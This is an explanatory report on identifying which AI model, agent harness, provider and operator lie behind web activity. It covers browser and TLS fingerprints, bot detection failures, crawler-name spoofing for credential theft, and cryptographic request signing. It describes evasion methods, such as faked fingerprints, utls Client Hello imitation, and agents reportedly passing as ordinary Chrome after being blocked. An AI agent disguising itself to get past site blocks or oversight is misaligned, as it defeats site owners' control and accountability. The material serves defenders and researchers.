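# Identifying which AI model or agent is behind observed online activity

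## What has to be identified?

Identifying the AI behind online activity means working out, from the traces left behind, which AI system produced them and who started it. These traces may be web requests, mouse clicks, text, code or commands typed on a server. For most of the web's history, the question was simply whether the activity came from a person or a program. It became harder to answer when companies began to sell AI agents, in which a language model decides each step of a task and other software carries it out. Agents now shop, fill in forms and submit code to software projects, and some attack computers.

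Suppose a visitor to an online garden tool shop searches for hedge trimmers, opens four product pages, puts one trimmer in the basket, fills in a delivery address and pays by card. The time between clicks doesn't match how any human shops, so the shop's staff conclude that an AI agent placed the order. A week later, the cardholder disputes the payment. The staff want to know which AI it was, and several answers would be true.

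That trimmer was selected by a model, the trained AI system that takes in the page and determines what to do next. Suppose it was GPT-5.4, from OpenAI. A model cannot click on anything by itself, so it needs a harness, the software that shows it the page, carries out the clicks and passes back the result. Here the harness was Browser Use, which anyone can download. The model and harness together make up an agent. A small company sells this one as "Errand", which is the agent product and the only name its customers see. The provider is OpenAI, which runs the model on its computers and serves it to Errand's maker. The operator is the person who typed "get me a hedge trimmer for under £90".

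*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent in much the same way, as a model plus whatever gives it basic functions, such as memory. It adds a useful smaller unit, the agent instance, which is one running copy with a particular user's history, tools and memory. Ten thousand people may be using Errand on the night of the order, but the disputed payment concerns only one instance.

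### Why one answer does not give the next

Even if the shop could prove that a GPT model bought the trimmer, that would not show that the agent was Errand, because many agent products share the same models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agent products and found that nearly all of them relied on three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Knowing that the agent was Errand would not reliably identify the model either. Errand's maker can change the model overnight and keep the name, so a fingerprint (a set of observable features that tends to differ from one source to another) may describe one model in March and another in June.

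The harness also changes the traces. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same web tasks through two harnesses, Browser Use and Midscene.js, and trained software to identify the model from its clicks, keypresses and timing. The software did well on new sessions from the harness it was trained on, but only about as well as random guessing on sessions from the other harness. The traces a website collects therefore depend on both the model and the harness, so a website that has only studied GPT-5.4 in one harness may fail to recognise it in another.

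Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran nine of their fourteen models themselves, on a machine with two Nvidia H100 chips. Whoever runs a model this way is both its provider and its operator, and no outside company holds a record of what the model received or wrote. A request can also pass through an intermediary company. The same researchers reached another model, Seed-2.0-Lite, through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models from many developers.

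The last thing to identify is the person or company behind the agent. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents are not legal entities, so existing institutions can deal with an agent's actions more easily if they can tie them to a person or company. They call this identity binding, which means checking who a person or company is and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare it to the licence plates and registries that connect cars to drivers. The link need not be public. An intermediary could hold the name and release it only for legal action, or confirm only that a real person stands behind the agent. There may also be more than one name to link, since an employee may run the agent, a manager may review its work and a corporation may employ them both.

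### Who can see what

How fully an observer can answer these questions depends on their position. The table describes the usual position of six observers, though individual cases vary.

| Observer | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| The website | Requests and the network address they come from; clicks, scrolls and keypresses, with their timing | The operator's instructions; the text passing between model and harness |
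| A network carrier | Which computers exchange data, when, and how much | The contents of encrypted traffic |
| A person in conversation with the agent | Its words, including its answers to questions | The account and machine behind it |
| An attacked server | Requests that reach it and commands that run on it | The agent's conversation, and its work elsewhere |
| The provider | Prompts, the model's output, the customer's account | Whatever the harness does without reporting back to the model |
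| A cloud host | The customer's account, the machines it rents and how heavily it uses them | In many cases, what the customer is running |

Two observers can see the same session differently. Meta's Muse, a personal agent for consumers, works through a browser inside a virtual machine in the cloud. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 99.3% of requests in a sample of Muse's traffic came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure. A shop that Muse visits sees requests from a data centre, while the user's internet provider sees a connection to Meta but none to the shop.

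Unlike the website, people who talk to an agent can ask it questions. But they may not know to ask, because most of the products that Staufer and colleagues examined do not disclose by default, to users or third parties, that they are AI.

The defender of an attacked server has less to work with, usually only the requests and commands that reach the machine. Investigators have long tried to identify who was behind an intrusion, and *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) adds the model and the harness as separate targets. In one campaign, Unit 42, the threat intelligence team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, was able to name DeepSeek as the model and Hermes Agent as the harness because the attacker had accidentally left session logs and configuration files exposed.

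A provider with good records can see more of the session than anyone else in the table. But the shop must identify the provider before it can ask for those records, and if an open-weight model is running on a private machine, there may be nobody to ask.

### Naming, linking and measuring success

Attribution means naming the model, harness, provider or operator behind some activity. Linking means deciding that two pieces of activity have the same source, without identifying it. If the garden shop finds forty disputed orders with the same rhythm of clicks and the same odd way of filling in the address form, it can link them and block the pattern without knowing what produced it. It should be careful, though, because forty honest customers of Errand would leave similar traces, and their common source would be software rather than a fraudster.

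Methods also differ in how much the observer intervenes. In passive identification, the observer only watches the system, while in active identification the observer gives it questions or tasks and studies the responses. Pasquini and colleagues reserve "active" for cases where the investigator can submit queries to the model and read its answers. They call a method "blind" when the investigator sees only the effects of the model's actions on its surroundings. They classify their own method as passive because the defender never queries the model directly. However, it uses decoy services that release a credential only after the visitor completes a task the defender designed, such as writing a change record. The method therefore fits neither category neatly, and the difference between watching and asking is better treated as one of degree.

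Researchers test all these methods in one of two ways. In a closed-set test, the true source is always among the known candidates, so the software only has to choose from a list. In an open-set test, the source may not be on the list, in which case the right answer is "none of these". Investigators usually face the open-set problem, since nobody has a complete list of the models in use. Closed-set scores are easier to obtain, but they depend on the length of the list. When Lugoloobi and colleagues enlarged their list from two models to fourteen, the score on one set of Wikipedia tasks fell from 0.97 to 0.78.

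Those scores are F1 scores, a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that 1,000 agent sessions reach the garden shop and that GPT-5.4 drives 100 of them. A classifier, which is software that assigns each session to a model, puts the label "GPT-5.4" on 120 sessions and is right about 90. It has found 90 of the 100 true cases, so its recall is 0.90. Of its 120 labels 90 are right, so its precision is 0.75. F1 combines the two:

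F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / 1.65 ≈ 0.82

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A classifier that labeled all 1,000 sessions GPT-5.4 would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 0.10 and its F1 only 0.18. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for every model on the list. If a classifier scores 0.82 on GPT-5.4 and 0.40 on the only other candidate, its macro F1 is 0.61, which is far from both scores. Precision also falls when the model being identified becomes rarer in the traffic, even if the classifier has not changed.

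In the experiment with two harnesses, macro F1 was 0.80 to 0.83 when training and test sessions came from the same harness, but only 0.10 to 0.21 when they came from different ones. Guessing among six models gives about 0.17.

For open-set tests, researchers often report the AUROC (or AUC), which is the chance that the software gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect result is 1. Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model out of the training data at a time and checked whether the classifier could tell that model's sessions from those of the thirteen it knew. With GPT-5.4 left out, the AUROC on one Wikipedia task was 0.84, meaning the classifier would rank a random GPT-5.4 session as more likely to be new than a random session from a known model 84% of the time. But even a method that is excellent at recognising a model it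 knows can fail to notice that a model is new. With Seed-2.0-Lite left out, the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, although Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify in the closed-set test on the same task, with an F1 of 0.96.

### How much agent traffic there is

The available counts come mostly from companies that sell bot detection, which have a commercial interest in the subject looking large and urgent. Pogorelec reported that one of them, DataDome, recorded nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests across its network in the third quarter of 2026, 41.5% more than in the second. The term covers much more than agents like Errand. Two Meta crawlers, programs that fetch pages in bulk, made 12.4 billion of the requests. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026) explains that one, Meta-ExternalAgent, collects material for training models, while the other, Meta-WebIndexer,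 indexes pages so that Meta's assistant can give current answers. A website that knows which company runs a bot may therefore still not know why the bot visited, and a bot may also be using someone else's name.

Agents that operate a browser as a person would are a far smaller group. DataDome counted 58.2 million requests from them in September 2026, up from 12.5 million in August. The September figure is about 0.7% of the company's average monthly total for the quarter. Agents also made up only 1.7% of the AI-driven traffic that a rival, HUMAN Security, observed in December 2025, according to PPC Land, a news site for the advertising trade. Training crawlers accounted for 74% of that traffic, and programs that fetch pages in real time for 24%.

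Growth since then has been very fast. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that HUMAN counted 2.6 times as many agent requests in October 2026 as in September, and about eight times as many as in August. Muse alone sent 59% of the October requests, within two months of its launch, and three OpenAI products sent about 30%. The shares that different vendors report are hard to compare. DataDome put Muse at 33% of agentic browser requests in September, but had detected it for only the last nine days of the month. HUMAN had earlier put it at 72%, as a daily average over an unspecified period.

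Most of this activity is browsing. In HUMAN's October data, 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% reached a checkout, so the hedge trimmer order belongs to the small minority of requests where mistakes cost money. DataDome measured sensitive activity more broadly. In its sample of Muse traffic, 8.9% of requests went to logins, payments, account creation, shopping carts and forms, and four fifths of those went to forms.

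### What an identification is for

The garden shop's most urgent task is incident response, which here means stopping the next bad order, and linking may be enough for that. To go further, the staff would want the product's name so they can block or limit it, and the provider's name so they can ask it to close an account. In the longer term, Pasquini and colleagues argue, server defenders who know which models and harnesses attackers actually use can follow those tools from one attack to the next and test their defences against them.

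Deciding who must pay or answer for the harm requires identifying the people or companies responsible. The model's name will not get the cardholder a refund. Someone has to connect the order to an operator, or show that the product's maker or the provider is partly to blame, to a standard of proof that a court would accept.

Compute governance regulates AI through the chips and data centres it runs on. If an open-weight model is doing harm and no provider can switch it off, the authorities may have to find the computers running it. An online shop's record of clicks will be of little help with that, but a cloud host's records of who rents which machines may be more useful.

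## How were bots recognised before AI agents?

Websites have dealt with automated visitors since the 1990s, when search engines began sending crawlers to copy pages for their indexes. Most operators had no reason to hide their crawlers, and websites mainly needed a way to give the crawlers instructions. Since 1994, websites have used robots.txt, a plain text file at the root of a site that lists which pages each crawler may fetch. A crawler looks for its own name in the file and usually gives the same name in the User-Agent line of its requests, where a browser would put its name and version.

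These methods fail when a visitor ignores robots.txt or gives a false name. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found AI bots widely violating robots.txt. It also cites Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic for many websites, which reported that the AI search company Perplexity got around the file by posing as ordinary users in the User-Agent line.

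Other bots call themselves Googlebot, Google's crawler, because few sites want to block it. A site can catch them with a reverse DNS check. It looks up the name attached to the network address that sent the request, using the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. If the name ends in googlebot.com, the site then looks up that name and checks that it leads back to the same address. The second lookup matters because whoever controls an address can attach any name to it, but only Google can add entries under googlebot.com. Some companies publish their crawlers' address ranges instead, so a site can compare the address with a list.

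A successful check identifies the company that runs the crawler, while a failed one shows that the name was false but not who used it. If a bot claims to be Chrome on a home computer, the site has nothing to check. Sites still use both kinds of check in 2026, and some now accept signed requests, which are harder to fake.

CAPTCHAs test visitors with a puzzle, such as reading distorted letters, that people once found much easier than programs did, and don't rely on the name a visitor gives. Even then, passing showed only that the visitor was probably a person, and failing could mean the visitor was a program or a person with poor eyesight. Websites still use CAPTCHAs, although Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria note in *FP-Agent* (2026) that browsing agents can use their models to solve them.

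### Browser fingerprints and behaviour

A website can often tell browsers apart by the information they reveal. For *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (2010), Eckersley collected eight kinds of information from 470,161 browsers, including the User-Agent line, screen resolution, time zone, plugins and fonts. Many people share a time zone or a screen size, but 83.6% of the browsers had a combination of details, or fingerprint, that no other browser in the sample had.

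Eckersley measured how much a fingerprint reveals in bits. If a share P of all browsers has a given fingerprint, its information content is

I = −log₂ P

A fingerprint shared by one in eight browsers carries 3 bits of information, and each further bit halves the number of browsers it could belong to. The average in this sample was at least 18.1 bits, so a browser picked at random would share its fingerprint with at most one in 286,777 others. The sample came from visitors to a site about online tracking, who were probably more concerned about privacy than most people and may have had more unusual browsers.

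A browser fingerprint can link visits made with the same browser, but it can't identify who or what made them. Changes to the browser did little to prevent this linking. Eckersley could follow 8,833 returning visitors by other means, and the fingerprints of 37.4% of them had changed. A simple program could usually match a new fingerprint to the old one, and 99.1% of its guesses were right.

Contradictions within a browser's fingerprint are more useful for catching bots than the fingerprint's rarity. Eckersley noticed 378 browsers that claimed to be iPhones but had the Flash plugin, which iPhones did not support. A carelessly disguised bot makes the same kind of mistake, but so does a person who disguises a browser for privacy. Eckersley also found that some privacy tools made their users easier to pick out because so few people had them.

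Bot makers responded by faking whole fingerprints. In *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) bought visits from 20 services that advertised realistic traffic. They gave each service its own web address containing a random string, so they knew every recorded request came from a bot and which service sent it. Of 507,080 requests, DataDome caught 55.44% and its rival BotD caught 47.07%. The two companies advertised accuracy of 99% and 99.5%.

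Many bots still faked their devices poorly, claiming configurations that no manufacturer sells. Venugopalan and colleagues wrote rules to detect these contradictions, which cut the traffic evading DataDome by 48.11% and BotD by 44.95%. The rules also flagged 3.16% of real users, so a shop with 10,000 human visitors a day would wrongly treat about 316 of them as bots.

Websites also record how visitors move the mouse and type. For typing, they usually measure how long each key stays down and how much time passes before the next one. A simple bot can be recognised because it fills in a field instantly or clicks without moving the pointer. Behaviour can even identify a particular person if there are earlier recordings to compare it with. Kang and colleagues cite a two-year study of 150,000 users, who lost 78 to 85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a browsing session. But bots can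 also imitate people, and Venugopalan and colleagues describe an earlier system that generated keystrokes and mouse clicks closely resembling a human's.

### TLS and HTTP/2 fingerprints

A website can compare the browser a visitor claims to use with the message that opens the connection, which arrives before any page loads. TLS is the encryption that protects "https" connections. To start one, the client (the browser or other program making the connection) sends a message called the Client Hello. It lists the encryption methods, or ciphers, that the client supports in order of preference, along with optional features called extensions. The message is unencrypted because the two sides have not yet agreed on a cipher. Its contents depend mostly on the client's encryption library, so a Python script and a browser usually send different lists.

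Althouse, in *TLS Fingerprinting with JA3 and JA3S*, explains how to turn the message into a short code. JA3, which Althouse and two colleagues at Salesforce released in 2017, takes five fields and writes them as numbers. One of Althouse's examples, with most of its ciphers left out, looks like this:

`769,47-53-…,0-10-11,23-24-25,0`

Here 769 stands for TLS version 1.0. The full version then lists twelve ciphers, three extensions, three elliptic curves (used to agree on keys) and one curve format. A hash function, which converts text of any length into a string of fixed length, turns the full version into the code `ada70206e40642a3e4461f35503241d5`. The same list always gives the same code, but swapping two items changes the code completely.

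That became a problem on 20 January 2023, when Chrome began shuffling the order of its TLS extensions. Foote, Kumar and Woodson explain in *Examining Chrome's TLS ClientHello Permutation* that Google wanted to stop servers from relying on a fixed order, which would have made later changes to Chrome harder. There were about a trillion possible orders, so practically every new Chrome connection had a new JA3 code.

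JA4, released that September, sorts the lists before hashing them. *Advancing Threat Intelligence* (Bocharov and Martinetti, 2024) gives the code for Chrome on Linux as `t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_02713d6af862`. The first part is readable and records TLS over the ordinary TCP transport (t), version 1.3 (13), a domain name supplied (d), 15 ciphers, 16 extensions and a preference for HTTP/2 (h2). The second part is a hash of the sorted ciphers, and the third is a hash of the sorted extensions and the signature methods the client accepts.

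A JA4 fingerprint keeps its three parts separate, which helps investigators link activity to the same source when one part changes. APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023) describes an unknown party that scanned the internet while constantly changing the single cipher it offered. Each change produced a new JA3 code but altered only the middle part of the JA4 fingerprint, so investigators could track the scanner by the other two.

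HTTP/2, the 2015 version of the protocol that carries web pages, offers a similar fingerprint once the encrypted connection is open. In *Passive Fingerprinting of HTTP/2 Clients*, Shuster (2017) combined the client's initial settings, how much data it is willing to receive at once, how it ranks its requests, and the order of certain header fields. One of these settings, the initial window, is the amount of data a client will accept on one stream before the server has to wait. Chrome 58 set it to 6,291,456 bytes, while the command-line program curl set it to 1,073,741,824. A visitor that identifies itself as Chrome but has curl's settings is very unlikely to be Chrome. Shuster stressed that the method identifies software, not the people using it.

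A TLS fingerprint often does not identify a single program. APNIC explains that a program written in Go will probably have the same JA4 code as other Go programs, because they share a TLS library. Anderson and McGrew (2020), in *Accurate TLS Fingerprinting using Destination Context and Knowledge Bases*, measured the overlap on real networks. Among the 100 most common fingerprints, the median one belonged to 24.5 differently named programs. They also examined 68 JA3 codes from a public list of malware fingerprints and found that 59 were more strongly associated with harmless software, such as Internet Explorer, Python and Java. Twelve of the codes each caused at least a million false alarms in ten days at one site. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) reports that a single tool may also show several JA4 codes, depending on the transport protocol and the state of the session.

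Anderson and McGrew got much better results by adding the connection's destination. For each program z known to use a fingerprint, their software calculates

score(z) = log P(z) + Σ wᵢ log P(fᵢ | z)

P(z) is how common the program is among connections with that fingerprint. Each fᵢ is a feature of the destination, such as the server's name or address, and P(fᵢ | z) is how often the program's connections go to a destination with that feature. The weight wᵢ is larger for more informative features, and the method picks the program with the highest score. If twenty programs share a fingerprint but only one of them regularly contacts a particular update server, a connection to that server is probably from that program.

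This raised the F1 score above 0.99, but the system had to match network records with reports from the computers, covering more than 50 million connections a day. Data over a month old made it less accurate. The method suits an organisation that monitors its own staff's computers, but it would not help the garden shop, because every connection the shop sees has the same destination.

TLS fingerprints are also easy to fake. Kang and colleagues mention utls, a freely available software library that can imitate any Client Hello. Bocharov and Martinetti of Cloudflare acknowledge this problem, and also describe customers who blocked an unfamiliar JA3 code that turned out to belong to a new browser release. Cloudflare therefore began giving customers data on each JA4 code's traffic across its network in the past hour, including the share of requests with a browser's User-Agent. A code from a new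 browser would then look less suspicious, but a bot that copied Chrome's code would benefit from Chrome's good record.

### Social bots

Researchers studying social media could not use any of this, because they could see an account's posts but not its browser or connection. From the mid-2010s, many of them relied on Botometer, a program that scored Twitter accounts from 0 (most likely human) to 1 (most likely a bot). *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* describes a system trained on more than 1,000 features, covering an account's profile, friends, network, timing, language and emotional tone. In 2018 the Pew Research Center used Botometer to estimate that automated accounts had posted two thirds of the tweets it studied that linked to popular websites.

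Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested version 3 of Botometer on accounts that were mostly easy to verify as human or bot. They collected daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. The humans included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and many of the bots openly described themselves as bots. Botometer's AUROC was 0.85, compared with the 0.94 its developers had reported on their own data.

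The larger problem appeared when Rauchfleisch and Kaiser adjusted the sample to resemble Twitter, where they assumed that 15% of accounts were bots. They used a cut-off of 0.76, which an earlier study had used to count bots among the followers of German political parties. Of the accounts above the cut-off, 41% were human, and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots. In a sample of 100,000 accounts, that means finding roughly 3,000 of 15,000 bots and wrongly flagging about 2,100 of 85,000 people. Botometer misjudged only 2.5% of the people, but they made up a large share of the flagged accounts because people far outnumbered bots in the sample. When the only humans in the sample were German politicians, the share of flagged accounts that were human rose to 76%.

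Scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27.2% of the newly collected bots crossed the cut-off at least once, so a researcher's count of bots could depend on the date.

Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who had scored above 0.76 and found one who automatically copied Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others hardly used their accounts. The developers had also warned on Botometer's website against treating everyone above an arbitrary score as a bot, so the researchers who did this are partly to blame.

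Version 4 of Botometer performed better, as the critics acknowledged, and *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* reports an AUROC of 0.99 for it. That score does not settle the dispute, because when bots become rarer, a larger share of the flagged accounts are human, and AUROC does not reflect this. Botometer stopped scoring new activity in 2023, after Twitter restricted access to its data.

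### What websites still use in 2026

Most of the other techniques are still used. Auth0, which provides login systems, has added JA4 to its bot detection, and *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that scraping tools such as Scrapy still tend to send distinctive Client Hello messages. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, visited 10,000 popular websites with four browser configurations and found that 46% of the sites checked for JavaScript properties that exist only in automated browsers.

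Far fewer sites blocked the visitors. Headless Chromium, which runs without a visible window and is popular for automation, was blocked on 15% of sites, compared with 7% for the other configurations. Gundelach and colleagues then changed the headers in its requests and concluded that headers alone had caused 75% of the blocks that only headless Chromium encountered. Much of the blocking in 2026 therefore still depends on information that a bot's developer can change in a few minutes.

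AI agents make the older signals less useful even when nobody fakes them. Wang and colleagues note that many browsing agents use a Chromium-based browser with an ordinary User-Agent line, and that some run on the user's own computer and connect from a home address. If Errand worked that way, the garden shop could check the address, the browser fingerprint and the JA4 code and find all three genuine. The shop would correctly identify a customer's browser but see no sign that a model was choosing the hedge trimmer.

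## Can an agent's stated identity be trusted?

If Errand gave its name with every request, as many AI companies' programs do, the shop would not need to guess. OpenAI's crawler for training material uses the name GPTBot, and the program that opens pages for ChatGPT users uses the name ChatGPT-User. But this name is only text in the request's User-Agent line, and anyone can enter any name there. Ordinary bots use AI companies' names to get past websites' defences, and some AI agents give the name of an ordinary browser.

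### Bots that borrow AI companies' names

Many websites let AI fetchers in because they hope to appear in chatbots' answers, which gives other bots a reason to use the fetchers' names. HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) examined two weeks of requests made under the names of 16 AI crawlers and classified 5.7% of the requests as fake. Impostors used the name ChatGPT-User most, sending about 2 million fake requests a day under it, compared with 10 million real ones.

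HUMAN counted a request as fake when its IP address was not on the list that the crawler's owner publishes. A real request from an OpenAI machine missing from the list would therefore have counted as fake, and nearly all the supposed fakes came from the Microsoft cloud network that OpenAI uses. However, anyone can rent a machine on that network. The supposed fakes also held steady at about 2 million a day while verified traffic moved between roughly 9 and 12 million, which suggests that the two had different sources.

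By 2026 attackers were using crawler names to hunt for passwords. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek* describes scanners that borrowed 13 crawler names from eight companies. Six of the names came from the same 824 addresses, in almost equal numbers. The scanners asked for `.env` files, where applications keep database passwords and access keys. Their ClaudeBot name matched Anthropic's exactly, but Anthropic's real crawler requested robots.txt more than any other file and never asked for credentials, while the scanners never requested robots.txt under any of the six names. Rijo (2026) adds in *Scanners posing as ClaudeBot hunt credential files from 824 addresses* that 263,849 sessions used the name Google-Extended, which is always false as a visitor's name because Google-Extended is a setting in robots.txt, not a crawler.

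Other security companies report similar impersonation. Fastly, which delivers and protects web traffic, counted more than 6 million requests in a single day that used AI bots' names to look for private files. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes one actor who used the names of 32 AI bots. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives Cequence's figures for an online marketplace that received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer agent in one week of October. All of them were failed sign-in attempts by attackers testing stolen passwords in bulk. Cequence counted only about two thirds as many genuine agent visits across five industries that week.

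All these companies sell protection against this traffic, and a count of requests does not show how much harm they did. GreyNoise could not confirm that any of the scanners' requests had returned a file. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026), a security researcher's account of an attack on honeypots (decoy systems built to attract attackers), gives better evidence of theft. The researcher had planted fake Amazon cloud credentials that would raise an alarm when used. Over six days, six rented Google Cloud machines ran the same script against the honeypots, using between 43 and 473 false names in each run. They took 53 credentials, and within ten seconds of each theft someone tried to use the stolen credential to run an AI model at Amazon's expense. The researcher could link the six machines through their shared script, even though the names they gave did not identify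 them.

### Checking the address

Sites can check AI crawlers against published address ranges, as they do with search crawlers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity all publish theirs in machine-readable files. For example, the garden shop's log might show a visitor that identifies itself as ChatGPT-User at 40.84.221.0, an address that sent over 14,000 such requests in HUMAN's data. OpenAI's list includes the range 40.84.221.208/28, which covers the 16 addresses from 40.84.221.208 to 40.84.221.223. The visitor's address is close to that range but outside it. If it is also outside every other range on the list, the visit fails the check.

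Duane Forrester, a search consultant, ran this check on a newly launched site and published the results in Search Engine Journal as *81.8% Of My 'AI Assistant' Traffic Was Fake*. Only six of 33 visits under the names of AI assistants came from a published address, as did only 107 of 799 visits under Googlebot's name. The share of fakes is far higher than HUMAN's 5.7%, probably because scanners try every site they can find, while real assistants have little reason to visit an unknown site. Thirty-three visits are also too few to draw many conclusions about the web as a whole.

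Forrester's program returned a third result, "unverifiable", when a list failed to load or a record was missing. Companies also do not always keep to their own lists. Of 36 visits under the name of Perplexity's crawler, 24 failed the check, but Perplexity is known to fetch pages from addresses it has not published, so Forrester could not tell which of the 24 were fake.

Address lists also suit large companies better than small ones. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that buying a dedicated block of addresses is slow and expensive. A company that rents cloud machines instead shares addresses with the cloud provider's other customers, and the provider may reassign them to someone else. If Errand ran on its customers' own computers, there would be no useful list to publish.

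### Agents that pass as ordinary browsers

On the basis of an experiment, Cloudflare accused Perplexity in August 2025 of posing as ordinary users. Cloudflare had set up new test sites whose robots.txt files barred all automated visitors, and had added firewall rules to block Perplexity's declared crawlers. Perplexity could still describe the sites' contents when Cloudflare's staff asked about them. According to the marketing agency Seer Interactive, Cloudflare observed that after it blocked the declared crawler, new requests arrived from changing IP addresses and networks, labelled as coming from Chrome on a Mac. Cloudflare then removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

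Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from Browserbase, a company that rents out browsers in the cloud, for Perplexity's. It said it used Browserbase only occasionally. It also argued that an assistant opening a page to answer a user's question is not a crawler, because it fetches only what that user needs and does not keep the page for training.

Perplexity described the test sites even though they were new and no search engine listed them, so it or a service working for it had very likely fetched them. But this does not show how many of the other disguised requests were Perplexity's. If they came from a shared cloud browser service, Cloudflare could have identified the service correctly and still named the wrong customer. Perplexity's other argument is about which rules an assistant should follow, and measuring traffic cannot settle that.

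Other agents also look like browsers. Pogorelec describes a personal agent that a large consumer platform launched in September 2026. The next day, a telephone company began receiving a new stream of automated visits, which grew within three weeks to between 19,000 and 32,000 requests a day. The agent signed in, read bills and put devices in shopping baskets, all while appearing to be an ordinary desktop browser. When a new version of the browser came out, the telephone company's human customers took about two weeks to move to it, but nearly all of the automated traffic switched within 48 hours, as if one company were updating all the browsers. This was good evidence that the visits had a common source. The telephone company let them continue because they were doing no harm.

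An agent may appear as Chrome for reasons other than deception. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, shows up as Chrome in a site's logs. Meunier and Major explain that an agent using Chromium may identify itself as Chromium so that pages display properly. Sites use the User-Agent line to determine both who is visiting and what the browser can display, and an agent may need a different value for each purpose.

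### How an agent can sign its requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that gives agents a separate, signed identity. The agent's company makes signatures with a private key that it keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check them. The method for signing parts of a web request comes from an existing standard, RFC 9421.

If Errand's maker adopted it, the company would put its public key in a file at a fixed location on its own website, say errand.example. Each time Errand sent a request to the shop, its software would write out a short text like this:

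```
"@authority": gardenshop.example
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://errand.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
  created=1796428800;expires=1796432400;keyid="NFcW…";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The last two lines are a single line, split here to fit. The text lists the site Errand is visiting, the site that holds Errand's public key, the times when the signature starts and stops being valid (one hour apart, counted in seconds since 1970), and a code that identifies the key. Errand signs the text with the private key and sends the signature in its request headers, with the details the shop needs to rebuild the text.

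The shop reconstructs the signed text from the request it received, fetches the file of keys from errand.example, finds the right key by its code and checks the signature. If someone has changed the site's name or the expiry time, the reconstructed text differs from the text that was signed, and the check fails. The shop can save a copy of the key to avoid fetching the file for every request.

The shop must also check that the key comes from errand.example. Suppose a fraudster signs a request with their own key, which the shop has seen before, but gives errand.example as the source. A careless shop might look up the key by its code alone, find the signature correct and blame Errand. Meunier and Major note that Errand's maker could neither notice nor stop this, because the shop never opened the maker's file.

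A valid signature proves that the sender of the request held the private key matching a public key published at errand.example. It does not prove who runs that website, and a fraudster can register a respectable-looking domain and sign every request correctly. It also does not identify the model, since the signatures would stay valid if Errand's maker switched to another one. Meunier and Major also state that a signature does not show that an agent is harmless or that anyone authorised the request.

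The signature may not cover the order. In the example it covers the name of the shop but not the page, so anyone who intercepted the request could reuse the signature elsewhere on the shop's site for up to an hour. Agents can prevent most such reuse by also signing the page address and adding a random number that the shop accepts only once. The delivery address and the choice of trimmer would still be unsigned unless Errand added a digest, a short code calculated from the contents of the request. The draft makes the digest optional because most bots only read pages, but it could matter a great deal in a payment dispute.

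A thief who copied the private key could sign as Errand until the company removed the public key and each website refreshed its saved copy. The draft includes no faster way to cancel a key.

OpenAI signs the requests of its ChatGPT agent, and HUMAN checks the signatures against OpenAI's keys. Cloudflare's first list of signed agents, in August 2025, also included Goose, from the payments company Block, and the cloud browsers of Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare checks signatures automatically for the websites it protects. But Meunier and Major wrote in August 2026 that most web requests had no signature, and stressed that a site can learn nothing about who is visiting from a missing signature.

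The signing standard is late. The *Web Bot Auth* charter gave a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, until April 2026 to submit a signing method for approval. The group adopted Meunier and Major's draft as its own only on 1 September, according to the document history of the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

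### Tying an agent to a responsible person

Even with a perfect signature, the garden shop would learn only that the order came through Errand. The IETF group has excluded the end user's identity from its work. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let a company publish further details about its bot, but these would still be the company's own statements. *web-bot-auth*, a guide to the protocol, counts 14 optional fields, including whether the bot follows robots.txt and whether it acts on a user's request or by itself.

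Chan and colleagues, who also proposed identity binding, go further and suggest giving each agent instance its own ID. The ID could link to other information, such as a certificate from someone who had tested the agent, or the name of a person or company responsible for it. If the disputed order had come with an ID, the shop could have asked Errand's maker about that one instance among the ten thousand running that night.

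*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how a person could give an agent limited authority that others can check. The design builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind "log in with Google" buttons, and uses three digital credentials. The first, from a service that knows the user, establishes who the user is. The second describes the agent. The third connects the two and states what the user has allowed the agent to do. For the hedge trimmer, the third credential might permit one purchase under £90 before midnight. A shop that checked this credential would turn down an order for £140, and would have evidence of what the customer had agreed to in a later dispute.

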